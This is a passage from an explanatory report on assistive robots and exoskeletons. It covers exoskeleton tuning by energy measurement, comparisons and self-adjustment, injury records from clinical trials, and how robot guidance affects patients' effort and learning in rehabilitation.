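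The policy has learned to keep force within the limit but does not guarantee it. The real robot sometimes exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons, and training penalized unsafe force only when it was more than 10 newtons over. Enforcing the limit would still require a separate force monitor, and Lu and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors for better control.

Low limits also restrict how much help the robot can give. Even if all six points on its arms pushed in the same direction at 15 newtons each, the total would be 90 newtons, enough to support about 9 kilograms. That might be enough to steady someone who can nearly stand alone, but not to lift someone who can't stand.

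## Fitting a robot that is worn on the body

A leg exoskeleton pushes on its wearer thousands of times an hour, so correcting each push is impractical. Instead, someone chooses a pattern of assistance that the device repeats at every stride. To choose it, they can measure how much energy the wearer uses, ask the wearer which of two settings feels better, or let the wearer adjust the settings.

### What there is to adjust

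A pattern of assistance consists of how hard the motors push and when. Engineers express the timing as a percentage of the stride, which runs from one heel strike to the next by the same foot.

In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (2024), Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues used an ankle exoskeleton that helps the wearer push off the ground. Four numbers describe its push: the peak torque, the time of the peak, and how long the torque takes to rise and to fall. In their standard pattern for a 70-kilogram person, the torque rises over 26% of the stride, peaks at about 38 newton-metres at 53%, and falls over the next 10%. The motor therefore starts pushing at 27% of the stride and stops at 63%, about when the foot leaves the ground. *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (2022) uses the same four numbers.

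A hip exoskeleton has to help the thigh swing both backwards and forwards. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the peak torque at 12 newton-metres in each direction, about 17% of the hip's peak extension torque in normal walking. They left the timing of the two peaks and the two changes of direction adjustable.

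The device also has to predict how long each stride will last. Schäfer and colleagues used the average of the last five strides, which works well on a treadmill at constant speed. If someone on a street suddenly shortens their stride from 1 second to 0.8 seconds, a peak planned for 68% of the stride arrives at 85% of the shorter one.

### Measuring energy use

Most researchers who optimise exoskeletons try to reduce the energy the wearer spends walking. An algorithm generates a batch of settings, and the wearer walks with each one. The algorithm then generates a new batch closer to the settings that worked best.

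Measuring each setting is slow. The wearer breathes into a device that measures oxygen and carbon dioxide, but breathing lags behind changes in effort, and the readings vary from breath to breath. The lag roughly follows

measured energy use = final value + (starting value − final value) × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the setting changed and τ describes how slowly the body responds. If τ is 40 seconds, the reading covers only 39% of the change after 20 seconds, and 95% after two minutes. Lakmazaheri and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two minutes of data. Earlier work put the error of such estimates at about 4%, compared with averaging six minutes of data.

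Their ten participants had an average age of 72. The protocol had each of them test 96 settings, which meant 192 minutes of walking over four sessions. For younger adults, about 130 minutes had been enough, but the researchers allowed an extra hour in case older people took longer to learn. They wanted to improve walking speed as well as energy use, so the algorithm minimised

cost = (time / normal time)² + (energy / normal energy)²

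Time is how long the person takes to walk a given distance, energy is their rate of energy use above rest, and the normal values come from walking in ordinary shoes. Ordinary walking therefore scores 2, and lower scores are better. A setting that makes someone 10% faster for the same energy scores 1.83, and one that saves 10% of the energy at the same speed scores 1.81. A setting that makes them 20% faster but uses 15% more energy scores 2.02, so the algorithm would treat it as worse than no exoskeleton. Someone who walks too slowly to cross the road before the lights change might still prefer that setting. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much older people value speed against energy, and they gave the two equal weight.

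With optimised assistance, participants walked 8% faster and used energy at a 19% lower rate than when they wore the exoskeleton with no torque. Compared with ordinary shoes, they were 4% faster and used 13% less energy, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers caution that a portable device would differ in weight from the one they tested, so the comparison with shoes doesn't predict what people would gain outside the laboratory.

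It is also unclear how much the three hours of optimisation helped these participants. Their best settings varied from person to person, but on average they were close to the standard pattern, which the final test didn't include.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Improving Walking Economy With an Ankle Exoskeleton Prior to Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that uncomfortable settings can also distort the measurements. Lakmazaheri and colleagues let people skip any setting they found uncomfortable.

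### Asking for comparisons

An algorithm can instead offer the wearer two settings, ask which is better, and use the answer to choose the next pair. Schäfer and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lee and colleagues used this method with an ankle exoskeleton. The wearer needs no breathing equipment and doesn't have to understand the settings, and the algorithm can make sure the search covers the whole range.

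However, each answer shows only which of two settings the wearer prefers, not how strongly. Lee's participants walked for about 28 seconds with each setting, so each answer took nearly a minute. When two settings feel alike, the answer is close to random. The study also didn't measure energy use, so it can't show whether the preferred settings made walking easier.

### Giving the wearer the controls

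The most direct method is to let people tune the device themselves. In a 2022 study by Ingraham and colleagues, people adjusted the size and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's push without seeing the values. They reliably returned to similar settings, so their preferences weren't random.

Schäfer and colleagues went further by letting people adjust four timings and then measuring energy use. The 11 participants were healthy, averaged 23 years old and had never used an exoskeleton. They walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second and changed the timings with a thumbstick while a screen showed the torque pattern. The researchers asked each person to find their "preferred setting that reduces walking effort", try the full range of every timing, and take at least five to ten steps with each setting. People stopped when they were satisfied.

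They took 10.9 minutes on average, and nobody took longer than 16.2. They typically tried about 30 settings, for about 19 seconds each, although one person raced through 111. All of them started from the same pattern:

| Event in the stride | Starting setting | Average preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| Torque switches to pushing the thigh back | 95% | 95.3% |
| Backward push peaks | 25% | 20.0% |
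| Torque switches to pushing the thigh forward | 50% | 44.2% |
| Forward push peaks | 70% | 68.1% |

People's preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride, or about a fifth of a second, which the averages don't show. People agreed most about when the torque should switch to pushing the thigh forward. The researchers suggest that a mistimed switch is easy to feel because the motor then works against the leg.

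With their preferred settings, participants used 16.6% less energy than with the exoskeleton inactive, and each saved at least 12%. The researchers estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing the device, after allowing for the energy needed to carry it. That is in the middle of the range for hip exoskeletons, including some that other researchers tuned by measuring energy use.

This is an impressive result for 11 minutes' work, but it doesn't show that the tuning produced the saving. The researchers later shifted the timings one at a time, by 4% and 8% of a stride in both directions, and found no significant effect on energy use. The average preferred timings were all within 6% of the starting ones, so the starting pattern might have saved nearly as much energy. The researchers didn't test it, though, and changing several timings together could have a larger effect than changing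 one.

People also searched rather haphazardly. They changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some explored a timing in only one direction. Schäfer and colleagues recommend that software guide the search, perhaps by suggesting settings the wearer hasn't tried. They also propose combining the methods, so that the wearer quickly finds a good region and an algorithm refines it.

| Method | Time spent walking | What it can miss |
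|---|---|---|
| Measuring energy use | 192 minutes for 96 settings | Discomfort, unsteadiness, skin damage |
| Comparing settings | About a minute per answer | Energy use, harm the wearer can't feel |
| Self-tuning | 11 minutes for about 30 settings | The same, plus settings the wearer never tries |

These times come from different devices and different people, so they are only a rough guide. Self-tuning is still clearly the quickest, and it is the best place to start for a wearer who can feel what the device is doing.

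### Feeling in control

The *sense of agency* is a person's experience of being in control of their own movement. Schäfer and colleagues measured it by having people walk for one minute with the exoskeleton inactive and one minute with their preferred assistance setting. After each walk, participants rated their agreement with four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movements of the exoskeleton". The average score fell from 0.80 out of 1 with the inactive device to 0.49 with assistance (p = 0.002). Individual scores fell for all but one participant.

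That is a large drop for a setting people had just chosen themselves. In an earlier reaching experiment the researchers cite, helpful assistance lowered the score by only 0.08, and wrong assistance lowered it by 0.2.

Part of the drop may come from the questions, which ask about control of the exoskeleton rather than of the wearer's own legs. An inactive exoskeleton follows the legs, so it is bound to score well. The participants' inexperience with the device may also have contributed. The study included only one assisted setting, so it can't show whether self-tuning gave people more control than a standard pattern would have.

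The researchers had fixed the strength of the torque, so someone who disliked being moved by a machine could adjust only the timing. A tuning system should also let people choose weaker assistance or none.

### What a preference measures

Suppose one setting saves 15% of the wearer's energy but tugs at the thigh, while another saves 10% and feels steady. A wearer who chooses the steady one may care about comfort, be afraid of falling, or be used to that setting. The fitter should pad the cuff in the first case, offer a handrail in the second, and allow more practice with the other setting in the third. The choice alone doesn't show which reason applies, so the fitter should ask about comfort, steadiness and effort separately, and measure energy use if it matters.

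Instructions also affect which settings people choose. Schäfer and colleagues told people to look for a setting that reduced effort, so their participants may have given comfort less weight than they would at home. People also can't feel small changes in energy use or timing, so some of the participants' fine adjustments were probably guesses.

Preferences can also change with practice. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people kept improving at walking with an exoskeleton for about 109 minutes. Lakmazaheri's participants had walked for longer than that, but their step rhythm still varied 42% more than in normal walking. Someone who forms a preference in their first 11 minutes is still a beginner and should be able to revise it later. In rehabilitation, the most comfortable setting may also be one that lets patients do less of the work themselves.

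Numbness is a more serious problem. Someone with a spinal cord injury may have no feeling where a cuff touches their leg. If so, their saying that a setting is comfortable is no evidence about the skin under the cuff. More comparisons or a better algorithm won't help, because the person can't feel the skin, so someone else has to look at it.

### Skin damage

The ISO limits on impacts and clamping don't cover a cuff that presses and rubs for an hour. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues write in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (2020) that safe ranges for this kind of contact don't yet exist, partly because rubbing forces are hard to measure.

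A review covered 50 studies of stationary gait robots, which move a patient's legs or feet through a walking motion while a harness carries some of the patient's weight. The studies included 985 people and reported more than 169 *adverse events* (unwanted medical occurrences) that could have come from the training. These affected between 8% and 13% of participants. More than half involved the skin or the tissue under it, mostly redness, grazes, bruises and discomfort from the harness. Small injuries like these can become serious in people with poor circulation or reduced sensation. None of the healthy participants had an adverse event, but there were only 14 of them, and each trained for a single day.

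The most careful account of skin damage comes from a trial of the ABLE exoskeleton, which has motors at the knees. In *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* (2023), Wright, Herzog and colleagues describe 24 people with spinal cord injuries who used it in two hospitals. Therapists checked their skin and asked about pain before and after each session. Nobody fell or broke a bone in the 242 sessions. The researchers recorded 81 adverse events, including infections and other problems unrelated to the device. They classified five skin injuries and three cases of pain as device-related.

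Two of the skin injuries were pressure sores at the base of one person's spine. Extra padding didn't help enough, so the person had to stop training for eight weeks and then resumed with protective dressings over the skin. Their skin was intact at the start of the trial, but they had a history of pressure sores elsewhere, a kind of risk that tuning by feel wouldn't reveal.

Any device that holds up a leg causes some skin damage. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* (2025) compared the ABLE exoskeleton with unpowered leg braces over 100 sessions each. Researchers recorded 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces.

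### Misaligned joints

An exoskeleton's hinge turns about a fixed point, but a human knee slides a little as it bends, so the two never line up perfectly. A poor fit makes this worse. If the device is clamped firmly to the thigh, the lower cuff has to move relative to the shin by

shift = 2 × distance between the two centres × sin(bend angle / 2)

If the robot's hinge is 2 centimetres from the knee's centre, bending the knee by 60 degrees shifts the cuff by 2 centimetres. Either the cuff rubs along the skin, or the straps hold it in place and the motor strains the joint. If the hinge is only 5 millimetres off, the same bend shifts the cuff by 5 millimetres.

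Torque settings can't correct misalignment, although a wearer might try choosing a weaker push. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* (Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and Font-Llagunes, 2021) links misalignment to pain, injury and a higher risk of fractures. Bessler and colleagues found more joint, muscle and bone problems with robots that have hinges alongside the leg than with robots that hold only the feet. But 31 of the 40 cases came from one study of children, so the difference is uncertain.

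### Falls and fractures

Most people with paralysis need crutches or a walker to stay upright in an exoskeleton, and they usually need a therapist beside them. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues found only one study that reported falls. Two people fell while learning to walk with forearm crutches, and a programming error caused a third to fall while standing up or sitting down.

Device faults are a particular danger because the wearer can't step away. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* (2023) lists the risks that the US Food and Drug Administration identified for powered exoskeletons, including falls, unexpected stops and unexpected movements. In the ABLE trial, one exoskeleton lost its connection to its phone app, and staff had to help the wearer sit down with straight legs. The wearer rated the pain behind the knee at 8 out of 10, though it ended as soon as the device came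 off.

People who haven't stood for years lose bone, so an exoskeleton that suddenly puts weight on their legs again can cause a fracture even without a fall. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 161 veterans. Everyone tried the exoskeleton first, and about half then trained further to use it at home for four months. Eleven fractures occurred during the study. Two were related to the exoskeleton, and nine had other causes, such as wheelchair falls.

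Both exoskeleton-related fractures were in the heel bone and occurred when the person first stood and stepped in the device, without a fall. X-rays suggested the bones might already have been broken. The researchers had excluded people with very low bone density at the hip or knee, but this screening didn't cover the feet. They then added foot X-rays to the screening, and no more device-related fractures occurred.

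That is encouraging, but the veterans used the exoskeleton at home for an average of only 86 minutes a week over about eight weeks, or roughly 11 hours in total. A common reason was that no trained companion was available. The trial therefore provides little evidence about daily use. It also found no significant improvement in its main measures of mental and physical health.

*Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* (Gagnon, Escalona and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar injury. One of the 14 participants had fractures in both heel bones after two practice sessions and one training session, despite passing a physical examination and a 30-minute standing test. Another hadn't mentioned a torn knee ligament, and their knee bent severely backwards at the tenth session. The team solved this by setting the exoskeleton to stop 3 degrees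 short of a straight leg.

Fractures can also happen after many sessions. Bessler and colleagues describe a patient who trained in the Lokomat, a treadmill with motorised leg braces, and complained of pain at the front of the knee at the start of the nineteenth session. The shinbone was broken. Later tests showed low bone density, but not low enough to have excluded the patient from the training.

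### Why nobody knows the injury rate

Of the 87 studies that Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues reviewed, only 36 gave information about adverse events. The other 51 may have had no injuries or may not have reported them. Counting those studies as injury-free could make exoskeletons look safer than they are, while leaving them out could make exoskeletons look more dangerous.

Studies also differ in what they count. Bessler and colleagues found 259 adverse events per 100 people for one stationary robot, the LokoHelp, and 3 per 100 for another, the Gait Trainer. The LokoHelp reports included many complaints of mild discomfort, so much of this difference probably reflects how closely researchers asked.

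Wright and colleagues counted an event as device-related only if they were sure of the cause. They rated another 11 skin problems, mostly redness that disappeared the same day, as "probably" related. Including these would raise the rate from 3.3 to 7.9 events per 100 sessions.

Small studies can't rule out rare but serious injuries either. None of the 24 people in the ABLE trial broke a bone, but this result is statistically compatible with a fracture risk of up to about 12% per person. Pooling studies would help only if they recorded fractures the same way and reported how many hours people spent in the device.

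Official records of adverse events are also incomplete. Bessler and colleagues reported that, as of 2020, US rules required manufacturers and healthcare institutions, but not individual clinicians or users, to report serious events, and Europe had no central public system. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the way researchers monitored and reported adverse events varied considerably. It also found that problems are most common when people first wear a device and after training becomes more intense.

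### A fitting procedure

A wearer's preference should decide only among settings already known to be safe. The following steps combine precautions from these studies, but nobody has tested them as a single procedure.

1. A clinician checks the wearer's bone density, past fractures, joint movement, blood pressure and skin, and maps where they have lost feeling. People who haven't stood for a long time also need foot X-rays. *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (2026) draws on a similar record, including sensation, bone density and any history of blood pressure falling on standing.
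2. The clinician sets limits on torque, joint angles and session length. The controller enforces the torque and angle limits, and neither the wearer nor an optimisation algorithm can change them.
3. A fitter lines up the joints and pads the cuffs. The wearer walks for a few minutes without torque, or stands and takes a few supported steps if they can't walk unaided, and staff then check the skin.
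4. Staff raise the torque gradually until the wearer no longer finds it comfortable or it reaches the clinician's limit. Whichever comes first becomes the top of the tuning range.
5. The wearer tunes the device within that range, starting from several different patterns. They then compare their favourites without knowing which is which.
6. Staff check the skin again after the session. They repeat the fitting once the wearer has had a few hours of practice, and check more often after any increase in torque or walking time.

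As with personal limits on contact force, the wearer's comfort can be a reason to lower the clinician's limit but never to raise it. For someone with numb legs, comfort is weak evidence of safety, so the clinician should start with a lower limit and raise it only after several sessions without skin damage.

Two timings that are each acceptable can make a bad combination, so limits on single settings aren't always enough. Schäfer and colleagues required neighbouring events in the stride to be at least 10% apart, which ruled out very abrupt changes in torque. Their rule was technical, but a clinician could restrict combinations in the same way, for example by allowing less torque when the knee is nearly straight.

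The wearer should always be able to reduce the assistance or end the session. When the session ends, the device should hold them up until they can sit down safely, even if it has lost contact with its app. New pain over a bone should also end the session, and training should resume only after a clinician has examined the leg.

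## How physical guidance changes a person's effort and skill

Patients in rehabilitation practise with a robot so that they can later manage without it, and a robot that does their share of the work can defeat that purpose.

*Slacking* is a drop in a person's effort while the robot is helping. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines it as an automatic, gradual drop that occurs when the person's movement errors are small. The *guidance hypothesis*, which is easily confused with slacking, holds that help during practice can improve performance at the time while weakening what the person retains afterwards.

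Reduced effort and poor learning can occur separately. A person may work hard throughout a guided session and still learn little because the robot prevented the mistakes they needed to learn from. Another person may put in less effort while wearing an exoskeleton they plan to use every day, without losing any ability they wanted to keep.

### Why effort fades

In *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007) studied ten healthy people on a treadmill. A small robot pushed one leg upwards whenever that leg swung forwards, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. People stepped too high at first, then learned to push down against the robot.

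In the model behind the study, a person adjusts their force from one step to the next:

next force = 0.76 × last force + 0.80 × error

Force is in newtons and error in centimetres. The second term corrects the mistake. The first term is a kind of forgetting, since the person keeps only 76% of the force they used on the last step. The leg itself behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 3 newtons per centimetre, so

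error = (load − person's force) / 3

These figures are averages from earlier experiments. With an invented load of 12 newtons, they give:

| Step | Person's force (N) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Eventually | 6.3 | 1.9 |

The person never cancels the load completely, because they need some error to keep relearning the force they forget. At 6.3 newtons, they forget 1.5 newtons per step and need an error of 1.9 centimetres to relearn it.

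Suppose a robot starts holding the foot at exactly the right height. The person has no error left to correct, so their force falls to 4.8, 3.6 and 2.8 newtons over the next three steps. After five steps, it has fallen by about three quarters, although the person never decided to stop trying.

Forgetting is useful in ordinary life because it lets people find less tiring ways to move. Hirashima and Nozaki (2012) explore this idea with a simulated neural network in *Learning with Slight Forgetting Optimizes Sensorimotor Transformation in Redundant Motor Systems*. Forgetting becomes a problem only when something else, such as a robot, makes up for the person's reduced effort without them noticing.

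### How an accurate robot takes over

Suppose the robot cares only about accuracy. It adds help whenever there is an error, and otherwise keeps its help the same:

next help = last help + 0.80 × error

The person and robot can settle only when the error is zero. But at zero error the person's force keeps shrinking by 24% a step, so the robot ends up supplying all 12 newtons and meets its objective perfectly with no effort from the person.

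The remedy is to make the robot forget too, by having it keep only a fraction of its last help. If the robot corrects errors as strongly as the person does, they settle at these values, with the leg's own stiffness taking up the rest of the load:

| Help the robot keeps each step | Person's force (N) | Robot's force (N) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 6.3 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
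| 90% | 2.8 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Judged by error alone, the last row is the best result and the first is the worst.

Emken and colleagues tried the 90% setting on four people. The robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the load. These shares are larger than expected from the table, probably in part because the real controller also anticipated the load. The researchers then switched off the load and the help without warning. People who have learned to resist the load step too low when it vanishes, which is called an *after-effect*. These four people had much smaller after-effects than after unassisted practice, so they had learned little.

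Patients also make less effort when a robot helps them. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes a robot that learned from stroke patients' errors how much help their arms needed. The patients let the robot do most of the lifting. When its designers added forgetting, which gradually reduced the robot's help, the patients worked harder and their errors grew only slightly.

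### Help that fades and comes back

*Assist-as-needed* control gives a person only the help they need to do the movement. Emken and colleagues derived their version by having the robot minimise

cost = ½ × error² + ½ × λ × help²

where λ sets the price of helping. In the solution, the robot keeps this fraction of its help from one step to the next:

robot's fraction = person's fraction / (λ × stiffness² + 1)

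With λ set to 0.1, a stiffness of 3 and a person's fraction of 0.76, the robot's fraction is 0.40. Any positive λ makes the robot's fraction smaller than the person's, so the robot withdraws its help faster than the person relaxes.

This first version reduced its help but never stopped helping, partly because it reacted to the ordinary variation in people's steps. The researchers therefore added a band of tolerated error. Step height had a standard deviation of about 1.3 centimetres, and they set the band at three standard deviations, or about 4 centimetres, either side of the target. While errors stay small, the robot ignores them and lets its help decay, for example from 10 newtons to 4, then 1.6, then 0.6. A step near the edge of the band or beyond it brings the help back.

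With the band, the robot's help faded to zero for all ten people and returned briefly after bad steps. Their after-effects didn't differ significantly from those after unassisted practice. The robot also prevented the large errors that people otherwise made when the load first appeared.

Assist-as-needed control slows learning because people experience the full load only gradually. Earlier work by the same group sped up learning by briefly making errors larger. Assist-as-needed control therefore makes most sense when large mistakes are dangerous or discouraging, as they are for someone who might fall.

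The settings are also harder to choose for patients than for healthy volunteers. A patient's movements may vary so much that almost any movement would fall within a band of three standard deviations, including the limp that the therapy is meant to correct. The fraction of force that people keep also varies from person to person, with an average of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so a robot that withdraws quickly enough for most people may still be too slow for a few.

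### Attention and effort after a stroke

Even a robot that forgets can't guarantee effort. Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, used one to support the weak left arms of people who had had a stroke. They followed a dot moving left and right on a screen. The researchers also had each person relax completely while the robot moved their arm, which showed how much force the robot needed to do all the lifting. From this they could work out

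person's share = 1 − (robot's lifting force / robot's lifting force with the arm relaxed)

In the ordinary task, the 13 people in the analysis supported about half the weight of their arms. When they also had to click a mouse whenever certain symbols appeared, their share fell to about a quarter and their vertical error doubled. The researchers then added a beep that repeated faster as the error grew. Effort and accuracy returned almost to their earlier levels, and people responded correctly to about as many symbols as before (63%, compared with 65%).

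The beep also increased effort when there was no distraction. It would be an inexpensive addition to a therapy robot, but the experiment lasted only one session and didn't measure recovery.

Slacking may slow recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* describes an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti, who estimated how strongly each patient slacked during robot therapy. Patients who slacked more improved less on a standard test of arm impairment. But this is a correlation, and people with more severe injuries may both rely on the robot more and recover less.

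People do not always slack when a robot helps them. In *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training*, a powered exoskeleton helped people lift their feet while walking, and neither stroke survivors nor healthy people came to rely on it. The stroke survivors saw a display of how well they were doing at each step, which may have kept them working. The healthy group mostly had no display, but their longest stretch of continuous help was 50 steps, perhaps too short for reliance to develop. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* found that the robot's help did not increase over five trials, but it included only two patients.

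Reinkensmeyer co-wrote the treadmill study, the distraction study and the 2009 review, which means much of the evidence for slacking comes from one group of researchers. The basic effect seems solid, but how much it limits patients' recovery over months of therapy is much less certain.

### What people keep after guidance

To test the guidance hypothesis, researchers have to take the robot's help away and compare people who trained with it to people who didn't. Garzás-Villar, Boersma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The interplay between haptic guidance and personality traits in robotic-assisted motor learning*, with 42 healthy people, and included 40 in the analysis. Participants held the handle of a small robot and swung a virtual pendulum to hit targets that arrived once a second. For half the participants, the robot also pulled the handle towards the best path during most of the training.

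While the guidance was on, it worked. Garzás-Villar, Boersma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Haptic Guidance during Robotic-assisted Motor Training*, report that it reduced errors by 29% and raised the force between hand and robot about fivefold. The later tests, without guidance, looked different:

| Fall in error since before training | Guided group | Unguided group |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after training | 28% | 38% |
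| One to three days later | 31.5% | 39% |

The guidance hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Both groups clearly learned, and after correction for the number of comparisons, the first gap was borderline (p = 0.05) and the second was far from significant. The guided group had also practised without help in six of the 30 training sets and had an unaided warm-up before the first test, which may have reduced any dependence on the guidance.

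Other kinds of physical help have also failed to improve what people retain. In *Manipulating Tangible Virtual Object Dynamics to Promote Learning of Precision Force Generation*, Garzás-Villar, Riera-Cardona and colleagues (2026) had 50 people launch a virtual curling stone by pulling a spring with the right force. For some, the spring's force stopped rising at the correct level, and the spring stiffened if they pulled further. They were more accurate during training than people with an ordinary spring, but no better days later.

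Beckers, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2020), in *Haptic human-human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation*, tried to repeat an earlier experiment that had found a benefit from being physically linked to a partner during practice. Eighty people learned to follow a target with a cursor that moved at an 80-degree angle to their hand. Some practised alone, while others practised with a virtual spring linking their hand to a partner's. The link made no difference to how well they later did alone, whether it was weak or strong, occasional or constant.

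Guidance seems to help some learners. Garzás-Villar and colleagues cite evidence that it improves learning in people who start out less skilled and in people who have recently had a stroke, while skilled learners may gain more from exercises that exaggerate their errors. This is plausible, because a beginner who misses every target learns little from each miss, and someone who can barely move may be unable to practice at all without guidance. Reinkensmeyer adds that physical help can make movements succeed, which keeps people motivated through the very large amount of practice that recovery seems to require.

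The advantage of training with physical assistance may not last. In *Randomized controlled trial of robot-assisted gait training with dorsiflexion assistance on chronic stroke patients*, people with a weak ankle trained with a brace that lifted the front of the foot. After 20 sessions, they walked faster and more independently than people who had trained with a sham version. Three months later, they had kept their gains on average, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

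### Walking with a robot or a therapist

The best-known evidence against robot guidance is a 2008 trial by Hornby and colleagues, reported in HealthDay's *Training with therapist improves walking after stroke*. In the trial, 48 stroke patients who could already walk had 12 half-hour sessions of treadmill training. A therapist helped a randomly chosen half by hand, while a robot called the Lokomat moved the legs of the other half. The therapist's group improved their walking speed more and could spend longer on one leg.

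*Active robotic training improves locomotor function in a stroke survivor* notes that researchers generally blame results like this on how much the robot guides the legs. That explanation fits the slacking model, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two groups differed in more than the amount of guidance. A therapist also talks, encourages and notices when someone is tired.

Results like Hornby's are also rare. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early Lokomat with no measures against slacking. In the other, the robot moved people's wrists while they stayed passive.

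More recent evidence slightly favours robots. In *Robotic versus Conventional Overground Gait Training in Subacute Stroke Survivors*, 89 people did 20 sessions of either robot training or ordinary walking practice on top of their daily therapy, and the robot group had better speed, endurance and balance afterwards. These patients were at an earlier stage of recovery than those in Hornby's study. *Robot-assisted training for post-stroke lower-limb dysfunction* compares five reviews of walking speed, four of which found a significant benefit. One put the gain over conventional rehabilitation at 0.05 metres per second, which adds 3 metres to a minute's walk. The quality of the evidence ranged from moderate to very low.

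So robot training can work about as well as conventional training or a little better, at least when patients have to do some of the work. A robot that moves the legs through a fixed pattern is probably a poor choice for someone who can already walk.

### How people respond to being moved

A therapist can also guide a patient through the robot. Luciani, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words*, tested this with 32 healthy volunteers, mostly students, in pairs. One person played the trainee and wore an arm exoskeleton, while the other played the trainer and saw a virtual copy of the exoskeleton through a headset. The trainer could grip a handheld device to take hold of the virtual elbow or wrist, move the trainee's real arm and feel its resistance. The researchers compared this with showing each pose over a video link, and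 the pairs could talk in both cases.

Guided trainees reached each pose about 3.9 seconds sooner, and instructions made up a smaller share of what trainers said. Trainers felt more competent, and trainees reported less effort. However, only pairs who had used the video link first were faster with guidance. The same statistical model shows no time saving for pairs who began with physical guidance, and guidance was about a second slower in the first round. People seem to need time to get used to the exoskeleton before they can benefit from someone moving it.

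The trainees' lower effort is welcome if the aim is to put an arm in the right place, though in therapy it could be the start of slacking. The researchers expect therapists to help only when necessary, but the study included no therapists and didn't test what trainees could do afterwards.

People also differ in how they react to the same guidance. In the pendulum experiment, guidance reduced errors by 21% for people who scored slightly above average on enjoying challenges, compared with 29% for the average person. The task may have become too easy to hold their interest. People who tend to attribute events to outside circumstances pushed harder against the robot after guided training than before it, while those who attribute events to themselves pushed less. Frustration with the guidance was associated with poor retention in people who like to explore, and with better retention in people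 who don't.

These findings are tentative because each group had about 20 people and the researchers tested several traits in many combinations. A clinic shouldn't yet use a personality questionnaire to decide how much a robot helps. Asking patients whether the guidance frustrates them is easier, and the therapist can act on the answer straight away.

What people believe about why a robot applies force may also affect how hard they try. Garzás-Villar and colleagues told all participants that they might or might not receive help, to keep them active. Beckers and colleagues told participants that the forces would sometimes help and sometimes disturb them. Neither experiment compared different explanations, so neither shows how much the wording mattered. Hearing "I'll hold your arm" could plausibly lead a person to relax, while "I'll catch you if you slip" could lead them to try. A fair test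 would use identical forces with both explanations and measure comfort separately from effort, because the most reassuring wording may also produce the least effort.

### When learning isn't the aim

In the exoskeleton studies described earlier, a drop in the wearer's energy use counted as success, but in a rehabilitation session it could be a warning sign. Someone who wears a device every day doesn't need to get better at walking without it, although they may still need enough strength to reach a chair if the battery runs out.

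Suppose a robot leads a person with poor eyesight by the hand through a hospital. The person wants to arrive safely, so it would be dangerous for the robot to gradually reduce its help or let them drift towards a door frame to learn from the mistake. The robot should guide steadily and predictably, and the person should be able to slow down, stop or let go at any time. The person doesn't need to put in much effort, but a weak sense of agency may be a problem, and a robot that picks the route also influences the person's choices.

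Many people want both kinds of help. A stroke patient may want to reach the bathroom now and to walk there alone by the summer. The robot could give full support for the first goal and assist-as-needed training for the second, as long as the patient always knows which to expect. A patient who expects full support could fall if the robot withdraws help to train them.

### Measuring dependence

Good performance with the robot can't reveal dependence, since a robot that does all the work produces excellent performance. Other measurements can:

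| Measurement | Sign of dependence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's force, compared with its force when the person relaxes | It rises while the task stays the same | Pain or tiredness |
| Occasional trials without help | Errors jump | Surprise at the change |
| A test days later without the robot | Guided people have improved less than unguided people | Unaided practice just before the test |
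| A changed version of the task | Performance collapses | The new version may be easier or harder for everyone |

The last measurement can also show what people have learned. When Garzás-Villar, Riera-Cardona and colleagues gave their curling players a stiffer spring, the force needed stayed the same but the distance needed fell from 9 centimetres to 7. Players tended to repeat the distance they had practised, so they had learned how far to pull rather than how hard. Scores on the original spring couldn't have shown this, because pulling it the right distance always gave the right force.

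Trials without help need care when a mistake could injure someone. The healthy walkers on the treadmill wore a harness to catch them if they fell. A patient needs at least that much protection, and staff can remove part of the help first to see whether the patient compensates.

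## When person and robot adapt to each other

When a robot withdraws its help as a patient improves, the robot and the patient are adapting to each other. The same thing happens when a person corrects a robot by pushing it, because people choose their pushes partly according to how they have seen the robot react. The basic update, however, treats a push as evidence of what the person wants and assumes that what they want stays fixed.

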